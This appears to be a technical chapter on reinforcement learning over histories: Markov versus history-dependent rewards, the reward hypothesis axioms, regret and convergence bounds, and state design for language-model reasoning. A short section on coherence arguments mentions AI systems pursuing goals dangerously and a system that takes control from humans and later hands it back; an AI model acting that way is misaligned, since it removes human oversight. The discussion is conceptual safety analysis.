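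The same construction works in an ordinary MDP, with $R_\pi(s,a)$ in place of $R_\pi(h,a)$, but only for policies that depend on the state alone. Suppose an agent at the door presses twice, waits once and repeats this forever. After a press, it sometimes presses again and sometimes waits. If a reward depends only on the previous and present actions, either it makes one of these choices better, and the agent sometimes makes a mistake, or it makes them equal, and many other policies are optimal too. An observer who trusts the two-state description can therefore conclude that this agent is not uniquely optimal for any such reward, whereas no behaviour would rule out unique optimality if the states were histories.

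### The dispute over coherence arguments

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction to argue that looking like a utility maximiser is no evidence of having goals. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories, even the policy of a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator. Shah was responding to coherence arguments, according to which an agent will do worse by its own standards than it could unless its choices maximise some expected utility. A very capable agent should therefore look like a utility maximiser, and some people concluded that it would pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah did not deny that future systems might have goals, but he thought the case had to rest on something further, such as the fact that people want to build systems that achieve things.

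*Consequentialism & corrigibility* illustrates the point with a restaurant customer from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, in a cycle that leads back to the first pizza. This wastes money if the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table, but a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth is spending the money competently.

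One reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that the missing link between coherence and goals is the simplicity of the utility function. This seems to identify the problem with $R_\pi$. "Win at chess" takes a page of rules to define and implies a move in an enormous number of positions. $R_\pi$ includes a complete copy of the policy, so it takes as long to state as the behaviour it is supposed to explain and predicts nothing that the observer has not already put in. However, simplicity is not among the coherence axioms, so adding it supplies the kind of further premise that Shah asked for. Simplicity also doesn't settle every case by itself, because a robot that twitches at random is very simple to describe.

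Other replies restrict what an agent may care about. If its preferences concern only the eventual state of the world, then running in circles is a waste, and Yudkowsky's argument applies. Shah agreed, but said that one would need a reason to expect such preferences. He also doubted that "world states" would be enough unless they were very coarse and covered only features that people care about. Coarseness matters because, as the student's blog shows, a complete snapshot of the world includes any records of what the agent did. With a good enough record, preferences over snapshots can express anything that preferences over histories can. Theorems about power-seeking also depend on what the agent's preferences are allowed to cover.

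Some defenders of the original argument say that training supplies the restriction, because a process that scores outcomes will eliminate agents that like going in circles. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) accepts Shah's observation but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals. These claims may well be true, but they are about how agents arise and change, so the theorem about optimal policies neither supports nor undermines them.

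Preferences over histories can matter in practice. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives the example of wanting humans to remain in control of an AI system. No ranking of far-future states captures this preference, because a system could take control now, hand it back later, and reach the same final state as a system that never took control.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Rewards defined on states have the opposite weakness. They may be unable to express what a designer wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward function. The environment has finitely many states, and the reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The designer may specify the task by dividing the agent's deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable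 ones, by ranking some policies above others, or by ranking sequences of states and actions. A reward expresses a division into acceptable and unacceptable policies if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. (A stricter version also requires all the acceptable policies to be optimal.) Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can express.

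Their central example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose different actions in the two states. In a two-step version, the agent chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ in the first state, moves to the second state whatever it chose, and chooses again. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the discounted rewards in the second. The last column pays a reward of 1 on the second step if the action differs from the first one, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

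| First action | Second action | Acceptable | Return from a Markov reward | Return from a history reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $a_1$ | no | $x_1 + y_1$ | 0 |
| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | yes | $x_1 + y_2$ | 0.9 |
| $a_2$ | $a_1$ | yes | $x_2 + y_1$ | 0.9 |
| $a_2$ | $a_2$ | no | $x_2 + y_2$ | 0 |

In the Markov column, the two acceptable rows add up to $x_1 + x_2 + y_1 + y_2$, and so do the two unacceptable rows. Alice therefore cannot pick numbers that make both acceptable returns exceed both unacceptable ones. The history reward separates them using only one remembered action.

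The example does not depend on these particular transitions, as a more general argument by Abel and colleagues shows. From any suboptimal policy, one can reach an optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever making the policy worse. If all acceptable policies beat all unacceptable ones, a path that starts from an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable ones. But the two acceptable policies here differ in both states, and changing only one of them gives an unacceptable policy. The task "always move in the same direction" has a similar problem in a grid where the state is the agent's position, and it too becomes expressible if the state includes the previous move.

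These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

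The theorem takes the set of states as given. Asked about rewards that depend on history, Abel and colleagues reply that these raise the question of whether the state space must change as well. They also doubt that an agent could reasonably learn such rewards, since the number of histories grows so quickly. If the state is the history, the two-step counterexample disappears. The negative result then loses its content, which benefits Alice.

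But a history reward cannot express every task either. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two states the agent visits, and the agent acts only once. Alice still wants a policy that would choose different actions in the two states. The expected return is the average of the rewards from the two states, so the sums in the table apply again and no reward can express the task. Letting the reward depend on the history doesn't help, because no single history records what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way.

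### What the axioms of the reward hypothesis add

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions that preferences must satisfy for this to be true. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They count one policy as better than another if its distribution over histories is preferred at every length from some point onwards.

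Four of their axioms are the standard ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Any two distributions can be compared (completeness). If $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$ (transitivity). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred (independence). If $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$ (continuity). Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function $u$.

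A reward for histories then follows at once. Writing $h \cdot x$ for the history $h$ followed by one more step $x$, define

$$r(x; h) = u(h \cdot x) - u(h)$$

The reward for each step is the change in utility that the step causes. Over any history, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one, so maximising the expected sum of rewards is the same as satisfying the preferences. Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivial. It also requires complete memory, since the reward for a step may depend on everything before it.

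Their fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, makes the reward Markov. In terms of utility it says that for every step $x$ and all distributions $A$ and $B$ over what follows,

$$u(x \cdot A) - u(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,\big[\,u(A) - u(B)\,\big]$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without numbers, as indifference between two gambles. When $\gamma(x) = 1$, for instance, someone who faces two equally likely histories must not care which of them has $x$ put in front of it.

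Their main theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ gives

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

They also formalised it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Here the preferences determine the discount factor, which may vary from step to step, so a designer who fixes $\gamma = 0.9$ in advance is making an assumption about the goal.

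The two-step task breaks the fifth axiom. After $a_1$ in the first state, Alice prefers $a_2$ next, and after $a_2$ she prefers $a_1$. The first preference requires the future "$a_2$" to have more utility than the future "$a_1$", and the second requires the reverse. The coin-toss version breaks independence instead, because Alice's ranking of actions on one side of the toss depends on what the agent would do on the other side, which has the same probability in every comparison. Adding the past to the state can repair a violation of the fifth axiom but not a violation of independence, because then no utility function over histories represents the preferences.

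A reward can also have several components instead of being a single number. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some Markov reward of this kind. In the two-step task, for example, one component could count uses of $a_1$ and another uses of $a_2$, and a policy would be acceptable only if both counts reached 1. Bowling and colleagues note that gaining this expressive power means violating at least one of their axioms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) derives conditions under which a scalar Markov reward can replace several objectives.

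Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and reward functions with quite different numbers can express the same preference. If rewards can depend on the whole history, a designer can specify any deterministic policy with its own reward function. This is useful for specifying a task, but it also means that an observer learns nothing about an agent from the fact that some reward function fits its behaviour.

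One can add to the given states only as much memory as the preferences need, instead of the full history. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives this memory for finite-horizon problems in which a person's tastes or attitude to risk may depend on past consumption. Two histories merge if they end in the same physical state, if the person is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and if they remain equivalent after every shared next step. Nerode and Witsenhausen recovered states from input histories in a similar way, but by comparing outputs instead of preferences. Under some regularity conditions, the result is the smallest memory that can be added to the physical state for Bellman's method to still work.

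In Alice's two-step task, the rule keeps only the first action. If the reward were $R_\pi$ for a policy $\pi$ that reacts differently to every history, no two histories would merge, so the smallest sufficient memory would be the entire history.

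## Learning when no state comes back

Planning methods start from known probabilities, but a learning agent has to find out how its environment behaves by trying actions. It can use what it learns in a state when that state comes up again, but states in a history MDP never recur.

### One update per history

Q-learning keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r'$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent changes a single estimate:

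$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r' + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action) and the old one. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate.

In the door example from the earlier sections, the agent earns 1 whenever it presses twice in a row, and the previous action serves as the state. Suppose all estimates start at 0, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent keeps pressing. Its estimate of the value of pressing after a press rises to 0.5, then to 0.975, and each further visit removes 5 per cent of the remaining distance to the true value of 10. After 90 visits the estimate is within 0.1 of that value.

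If outcomes are random, the step size has to shrink over time so that the noise averages out. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard conditions, which must hold for every state and action:

$$\sum_{n} \alpha_n(s,a) = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n} \alpha_n(s,a)^2 < \infty$$

The step size $\alpha_n(s,a)$ at step $n$ is 0 whenever the agent is not taking action $a$ in state $s$. Step sizes are at most 1, so their sum can be infinite only if infinitely many of them are above 0. The first condition therefore requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. When the conditions hold in a finite MDP with bounded rewards, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1.

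Majeed remarks that an agent can reach a state many times through different histories, but reaches any history only once. In one unbroken stream of experience, each history-action pair therefore gets at most one update, and its step sizes sum to at most 1. The convergence guarantee is vacuous because its conditions require that sum to be infinite.

Whenever the agent chooses an action, its history is new, so it relies on estimates it has never updated, and each update changes an entry it will never read again. If all estimates start at 0 and the agent breaks ties by waiting, it will wait at the door forever. If it breaks ties at random, it will press at random forever and earn 0.25 per step, whereas a two-state learner can come to earn 1. Majeed avoids this problem by grouping histories into finitely many recurring states, which need not be Markov as long as the histories in each group have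 the same optimal action values.

### Episodes and their price

Some environments restart from time to time, as games do. If the door resets after every $H$ steps, short histories recur. An agent that keeps exploring will then try every action in each of them infinitely often, so the convergence theorem applies again.

But it gives no bound on the time required. An agent that picks among $A$ actions at random follows any particular sequence of $H$ actions once in $A^H$ episodes on average. With two actions, that is once in 1,024 episodes for $H = 10$ and once in about 1.1 trillion for $H = 40$. Random observations make each full history even rarer.

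Many environments never start over. Dong and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses the World Wide Web through a computer terminal, with keystrokes as actions and screen pixels as observations. They therefore assume a single endless stream of interaction. They also point out that learning guarantees usually depend on the number of environment states, which is effectively infinite in such a case.

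### A regret bound and its diameter

Convergence is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses before it converges. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) bounds this loss for an algorithm called UCRL2. The loss is the difference between $T$ times the best achievable long-run average reward and the agent's total undiscounted reward over $T$ steps.

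UCRL2 counts how often it has taken each action in each state and records the average reward and the next states. From these data, it works out which MDPs are still plausible. It follows the best policy for the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, then recomputes. The agent either earns the predicted reward or gathers data that correct the optimistic estimate.

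With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le 34\, D\, S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}$$

for an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The remaining quantity is the diameter:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\,\right]$$

$D$ is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this time is longest. Jaksch and colleagues explain that some such quantity seems unavoidable because a learner that tries a bad action may land in a bad part of the MDP, and it can then need up to $D$ steps to get back.

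In a history MDP, a longer history can never lead to a shorter one, so the diameter $D$ is infinite. The regret bound is then infinite too, and so weaker than the trivial bound of $T$.

Besides the infinite diameter, the number of states is also a problem. In $T$ steps the agent passes through $T$ different histories, so $S$ is at least $T$, and $34\,D\,S\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$ would exceed $T$ even if $D$ were 1. The table below shows both effects for the door. Its last column gives the number of steps after which UCRL2's bound first drops below $T$, with $\delta = 0.05$. In the two middle rows, the door resets after every ten steps.

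| Description of the door | States | Diameter | Steps until the bound beats $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action, no resets | 2 | 1 | about 137,000 |
| Previous action and step number, resets | 19 | 10 | about 2 billion |
| Full action log, resets | 1,023 | 18 | about 27 trillion |
| Full action log, no resets | infinite | infinite | never |

These figures come from a worst-case bound. UCRL2 would probably learn the door much sooner in the first three rows, but that isn't guaranteed.

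No algorithm can avoid the dependence on $S$ for MDPs in general. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm, and for suitable values of $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$, there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Later algorithms lowered the upper bound to the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$, up to logarithms. When $S$ is at least $T$, even this is at least of order $T\sqrt{DA}$, which grows as fast in $T$ as the trivial bound.

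A bound's dependence on the diameter is easier to remove than its dependence on the number of states. Jaksch and colleagues describe an algorithm by Bartlett and Tewari whose bound replaces $D$ with a smaller quantity, roughly an upper limit on how much total reward an optimal agent can lose by starting in one state instead of another. At the door this loss is exactly 1, because an agent that starts after a wait must make one press without reward. Unrolling the state by adding the action log changes the diameter but not this quantity.

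Dong and colleagues use a related measure. The averaging time of a policy $\pi$ is the smallest $\tau$ for which

$$\left|\lambda_\pi(h,T) - \lambda_\pi\right| \le \frac{\tau}{T}$$

for every history $h$ and every $T$, where $\lambda_\pi(h,T)$ is the expected average reward over the $T$ steps after $h$, and $\lambda_\pi$ is the long-run average. The policy "always press" has a long-run average of 1 and earns at least $T-1$ in any $T$ steps, so its averaging time is 1 however much of the past the state contains. This takes care of $D$. To get rid of $S$, they count the states that the agent itself maintains, which requires the agent to have a summary of the past.

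### A small world that the agent cannot see

The lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues concerns the worst MDP with $S$ states. The door's history tree is far from the worst case, since a two-state machine generates all of it. An algorithm might be able to exploit this and learn at a speed that depends on the small machine.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, show that this hope fails in general. Their counterexample is a combination lock with $H$ steps. Each step has two hidden states, "good" and "bad", and the agent starts in the good one. In each good state, one of the $A$ actions leads to the next good state, and every other action leads to the bad side, which the agent cannot leave before the episode ends. The agent sees only which step it is on. It receives no reward until the last step, where it gets 1 with probability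 $1/2 + \varepsilon$ if all its actions were right, and with probability $1/2$ otherwise.

An agent that gets the first 29 of 30 actions right sees exactly the same thing as an agent that gets none right. Trying one sequence therefore gives no information about the others, except that at most one sequence can be the best. The task is the same as finding the best of $A^H$ slot machines when all the others pay out equally often. They prove that no algorithm can find the right sequence with probability above $2/3$ from $A^H/(72\varepsilon^2)$ episodes or fewer.

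By contrast, an agent that can see the hidden state can try each action once in each state in at most $2HA$ episodes. After that, it only has to compare the rewards for the $2A$ combinations of final state and final action. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 4,000 episodes are enough for this comparison at 95 per cent confidence.

| Steps | Hidden states | Episodes to map visible states (at most) | Episodes with hidden states (more than) |
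|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 1,422 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 1.5 million |
| 30 | 60 | 120 | 1.5 billion |

The visible states don't help at ten steps, because comparing rewards dominates the computation, but at thirty steps they reduce an infeasible computation to one that takes an afternoon.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the bound of order $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ holds even if the agent knows that the best policy depends only on the current observation, as it does in the lock, where the observation gives the step number. The bound also holds if the agent instead has a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. They also give an algorithm that learns quickly if the optimal action values depend only on the current observation and action, the correct function is on the list, and transitions are deterministic.

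So learning over histories can be inherently exponentially hard, even when the underlying environment is tiny. But in the door example, the difficulty comes entirely from describing the environment by its histories, because the door itself is easy to learn about.

### Text as the state

The largest current use of a history MDP is in language models. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, spell out the decision process behind the usual way of training such models to reason. The state is the prompt followed by all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model has produced so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it:

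$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus a_t$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. This process satisfies the Markov property trivially, and Aghajohari and colleagues note that its state grows without limit. It is the action log from the earlier construction, with a prompt in front.

Training succeeds anyway, partly because common methods do not try to learn a value for every state. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, requires only one state to recur, the prompt. It has the model answer the same prompt several times, scores each answer as a whole, and then makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse ones less likely.

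Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that this way of defining the state limits language models. They begin with a combination lock with ten positions in a row and two actions. The right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained two small neural networks with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a network. The first network received the current position and learned the combination within 30,000 steps. The second received the list of past actions and had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps.

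The $A^H$ bound alone does not explain this failure. Ten choices between two actions allow only 1,024 sequences, and 800,000 steps are enough for 80,000 attempts of ten steps each. An agent acting at random would have found the right sequence about 78 times, and a table with one entry per sequence could have recorded it. The failure must also be partly due to how the network learned from so few successes.

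The comparison also changes two things at once. The agent that sees its position learns immediately whether an action was right, while the other gets no such information. A full history would include the positions. Separating the two effects requires a third learner that sees both the states and the whole past, and Yuan and Xie include one in their main experiment.

### Three puzzles

The main experiment uses Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) and Futoshiki (filling a grid with numbers that must obey inequality signs). In each puzzle, the current board is a Markov state. Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, separately on each puzzle. They first trained it briefly to imitate example solutions (the warm-up), then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise.

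One version of the model saw the initial board and the moves made since, another saw only the current board, and the third saw every board and every move so far. Each cell below gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by the percentage of puzzles the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| What the model sees | Stage | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First board and moves | warm-up | 16.1 / 98.0 | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 5.0 |
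| First board and moves | trained | 93.5 / 97.0 | 2.3 / 4.0 | 0.1 / 7.0 |
| Current board | warm-up | 34.2 / 100.0 | 0.4 / 28.0 | 0.1 / 11.0 |
| Current board | trained | 97.1 / 98.0 | 76.1 / 81.0 | 75.0 / 85.0 |
| All boards and moves | warm-up | 8.6 / 96.0 | 1.4 / 61.0 | 0.3 / 20.0 |
| All boards and moves | trained | 91.1 / 96.0 | 57.4 / 67.0 | 44.4 / 55.0 |

On harder puzzles than those in training, the results were:

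| What the model sees | Stage | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First board and moves | warm-up | 3.1 / 64.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| First board and moves | trained | 69.2 / 82.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Current board | warm-up | 8.7 / 86.0 | 0.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Current board | trained | 77.8 / 82.0 | 31.6 / 37.0 | 42.6 / 53.0 |
| All boards and moves | warm-up | 1.9 / 62.0 | 0.2 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
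| All boards and moves | trained | 71.2 / 82.0 | 30.2 / 34.0 | 16.9 / 21.0 |

In Sokoban, showing the model the boards raises its success rate from 2.3 to 57.4 per cent, even when it still sees the whole past. Removing the past raises the rate further, to 76.1 per cent. So most of the gain comes from seeing the state, and a smaller part from removing the past. On the harder Sokoban puzzles, removing the past adds almost nothing (31.6 against 30.2 per cent).

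The models that saw only moves improved most where their success rate after the warm-up was highest. Qwen3-4B solved 16.1 per cent of Sudoku attempts after the warm-up and 93.5 per cent after training, and Qwen2.5-3B went from 6.6 to 61.3 per cent in Futoshiki. In the other four cases, the success rate was 0.5 per cent or less after the warm-up and never rose above 2.3 per cent. Models that saw the current board also started below 0.5 per cent in three cases, yet reached 75 per cent or more in each. Seeing the board seems mainly to help a model start learning when successes are rare.

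Two further tests by Yuan and Xie support this reading. In the first, they told the learner after each move how that move compared with the best one, so it no longer had to wait for a rare success. Qwen3-4B's Futoshiki score from moves alone then rose from 0.1 to 54.8 per cent, against 64.8 per cent from the board. In the second, the models only imitated solutions, from a larger set of examples. In Futoshiki, they scored 57.9 per cent from moves alone, 62.5 from the board alone, and about the same, 61.0, from all boards and moves. Sokoban is an exception, since imitation from moves alone still gave only 2.2 per cent, against 56.2 from the board, apparently because the model could not work out where the boxes were.

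Yuan and Xie also tested which parts of its input the model trained on the full history used. Without the current board, its success rate fell to between 0 and 1.7 per cent. With only the current board, it fell from 89.1 to 39.2 per cent in Sudoku, from 44.2 to 26.6 in Futoshiki, and from 58.2 to 3.1 in Sokoban. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the current state. The results support this better for Sudoku and Futoshiki than for Sokoban, although a model may also do worse simply because its input is unfamiliar.

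### Two bounds and what they cover

Yuan and Xie back their experiments with two upper bounds on how far the best policy found in training falls short of the optimal one. Both assume deterministic transitions, rewards between 0 and 1, and $H$ steps. For a learner that uses action sequences, the shortfall is at most

$$H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\, C_{\text{seq}}\, \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$$

and for a learner that uses states predicted by a transition model, it is at most

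$$H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\, C_{\text{state}}\, \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3 \varepsilon_P$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ measures how imperfectly the algorithm improves its policy given its own estimates, and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in those estimates on the learner's own experience. The factor $C$ is there because the learner needs accurate estimates where the optimal policy goes, which may be somewhere it has seldom been. For sequences,

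$$C_{\text{seq}} = \sqrt{\max_{t,h}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(t)}}\left[\left(\frac{d^{*}(s_1, a_{1:h})}{d^{(t)}(s_1, a_{1:h})}\right)^2\right]}$$

where $d^{*}$ and $d^{(t)}$ are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the learner's policy in training round $t$ start in $s_1$ and take the actions $a_1$ to $a_h$. $C_{\text{state}}$ has the same form, with the state and action at step $h$ in place of the whole sequence.

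At the door, a learner that acts at random follows the optimal sequence of $H$ presses with probability $2^{-H}$, so $C_{\text{seq}} = 2^{H/2}$, which is 32 for ten steps and 1,024 for twenty. But at each step after the first, the learner's previous and current actions are both presses with probability $1/4$, so $C_{\text{state}} = 2$ for any number of steps.

The last term accounts for errors in the predicted states. If the transition model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon_P$ per step, the predicted state is wrong at any step with probability at most $H\varepsilon_P$. A wrong state can distort the comparison of actions by at most $2H$, so summing over $H$ steps gives $2H^3\varepsilon_P$. Since no policy can fall short by more than $H$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon_P$ is below $1/(2H^2)$. This requires the model to be right more than 99.5 per cent of the time for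 ten steps, and more than 99.875 per cent for twenty.

Yuan and Xie illustrate the advantage of states with their lock, but the bounds explain less of this advantage than they suggest. Only one sequence leads to the last position in ten steps, so a learner that acts at random is equally likely to be in that position at the last step and to follow that sequence, and both factors are 32. States reduce the factor only if many sequences lead to the same state, as at the door or in a Sudoku that one can fill in any order. On the lock, seeing the position helps instead because the agent can learn the first action, then the second, and so reach later positions more and more often. The factor $C$ doesn't reflect this improvement because it is determined by the worst policy of the whole training run, including the first.

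A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove faster learning, since the larger one may be loose. Yuan and Xie cite a lower bound by Foster and colleagues (2025) that is closer to such a proof. It applies when training penalises a model for departing from its original version, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. The number of samples must then be at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{ C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \right\}$$

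where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest factor by which the optimal model makes any response more likely than the original did, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the original model almost never produces a good response, both quantities can be enormous. This agrees with the puzzle results for models that saw only moves, which improved a lot only when they already had some success.

The design of the experiments limits how far their results generalise. The puzzles are deterministic. During training the models acted in the real puzzle, so the boards they saw were always correct, and a separate model predicted the boards only at test time. Someone also had to know that the board was the right state.

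Most importantly, the near-zero scores come from models that Yuan and Xie did not let reason step by step. When they allowed it, Qwen3-4B worked out future boards in its reasoning and tried to solve the whole puzzle at once. A model that reasons can therefore write down the missing state itself, so these scores are probably weak evidence about models allowed to reason.

### What a neural network can add

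A table updates the estimates for one history at a time, but a neural network computes its estimates for all histories from the same parameters, so an update after one history also changes the estimates for others. At the door, a network could learn to use only the last action in the log. It would then in effect have four estimates instead of an unlimited number, and each would be updated every few steps. The network could therefore learn without any history recurring, although the history would still be its formal state.

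The theorems about Q-learning tables and UCRL2 cannot take this into account, because they treat any two states as unrelated until the data show otherwise. Other theorems state the missing assumption explicitly. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) defines the Bellman rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the errors of candidate value functions can vary across the situations that different policies lead to. The paper gives an algorithm that needs an amount of data polynomial in this rank, regardless of the number of distinct observations. The rank is small in many well-studied settings, so an agent can have a guarantee even if it never sees the same observation twice.

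A network helps when histories that look alike to it also have similar prospects. This condition fails on the lock of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where a sequence with one mistake is worth no more than one with thirty, so a network has no pattern to learn before it has found the answer. The puzzles do have a pattern, and the models that received feedback on every move learned to play from lists of moves, though less well than from boards. According to Yuan and Xie, this is because a model given the board automatically treats all routes to it alike, whereas a model given the moves has to learn that those routes are equivalent.

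Generalisation thus gives Cohen's earlier argument some support. A capable agent may do well with the history as its state because its network acts as a state map. But any guarantee would then come from the structure that the network and the environment share, not from calling the environment an MDP.

### Reasoning with a bounded state

Aghajohari and colleagues took the opposite approach and limited the model's context. Their method, Delethink, lets a model reason for up to 8,000 tokens, then keeps only the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000. The model continues for another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. In five rounds it can produce 24,000 tokens with no more than about 8,000 in context at once, apart from the question.

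Deleting text changes the environment, whereas a summary would describe the old environment more briefly. The deleted text can no longer influence anything, so the shortened text is a Markov state by construction. The model may lose information it needs, so it has to learn to write down whatever matters before the next deletion.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics in this way and compared it with one that kept its full text, also up to 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model scored as high or higher on three mathematics competitions, and about the same on science questions and programming. When both could reason for longer than in training, the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the other levelled off. Smaller windows reduced accuracy, slightly at 4,000 tokens and more at 2,000.

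A fixed window mainly saves computation. The computation needed to process a growing text rises with the square of its length, but with a fixed window it rises in proportion to the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training at an average length of 96,000 tokens would take 27 months on a single H100 processor with the full text, and 7 months with Delethink.

However, a bounded state does not restore the guarantees for tabular methods. Even with only two possible tokens, a text of 4,000 tokens could take $2^{4000}$ different forms, so the same state will practically never occur twice and the model still depends on generalisation.

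How much a model can forget without doing worse depends on the task. Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would make Delethink fail and chose crosswords, where the solver must keep track of every word found so far. They tested two larger models without training them for the method. Both did about as well with deletions as without on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids, since the words and the partly filled grid may not fit into the text that is kept. Yuan and Xie note more generally that shortening a history does not by itself produce a Markov state.

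## Summaries of the past that preserve the guarantees

An agent can safely discard any part of its history that makes no difference to what happens next. At the door, it can discard every action before the last one.

### Markov state maps

A state map $\phi$ sends each history to a state in a smaller set. To find the probability of a particular next state and reward, add up the probabilities of all the observations that lead there:

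$$P_\phi(s' r' \mid h a) = \sum_{o' :\, \phi(h a o' r') = s'} P(o' r' \mid h a)$$

The map is Markov if this probability is the same for all histories that $\phi$ sends to the same state. We can then write it as $p(s', r' \mid s, a)$ with $s = \phi(h)$, which defines an ordinary MDP on the smaller set. Hutter notes that this condition is essentially stochastic bisimulation, an older test for whether two states of a system can be merged, applied to histories instead of states.

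In the door example, let $\phi(h)$ be the last action in history $h$. The actions determine what the agent sees, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible histories after 20 steps. Half of them map to "press" and half to "wait". A press on the next step opens the door after every history in the first group and after none in the second, so two states replace all of these histories.

Solving the small MDP also solves the original problem. Hutter's proof is short. Let $q^*$ be the optimal action values of the small MDP, and let $d$ be the largest gap between the two sets of values:

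$$d = \sup_{h,\,a} \left|\, q^*(\phi(h), a) - Q^*(h, a) \,\right|$$

This is finite because all returns are between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. We can group the possible observations in the Bellman equation for $Q^*(h,a)$ by the state they lead to. Since the map is Markov, each group has the same probability as the corresponding next state in the equation for $q^*(\phi(h),a)$. The immediate rewards therefore cancel, and only the discounted future values can differ, by at most $\gamma d$. So $d \le \gamma d$, and $d$ must be 0, as in the earlier proof that the Bellman equation over histories has only one bounded solution.

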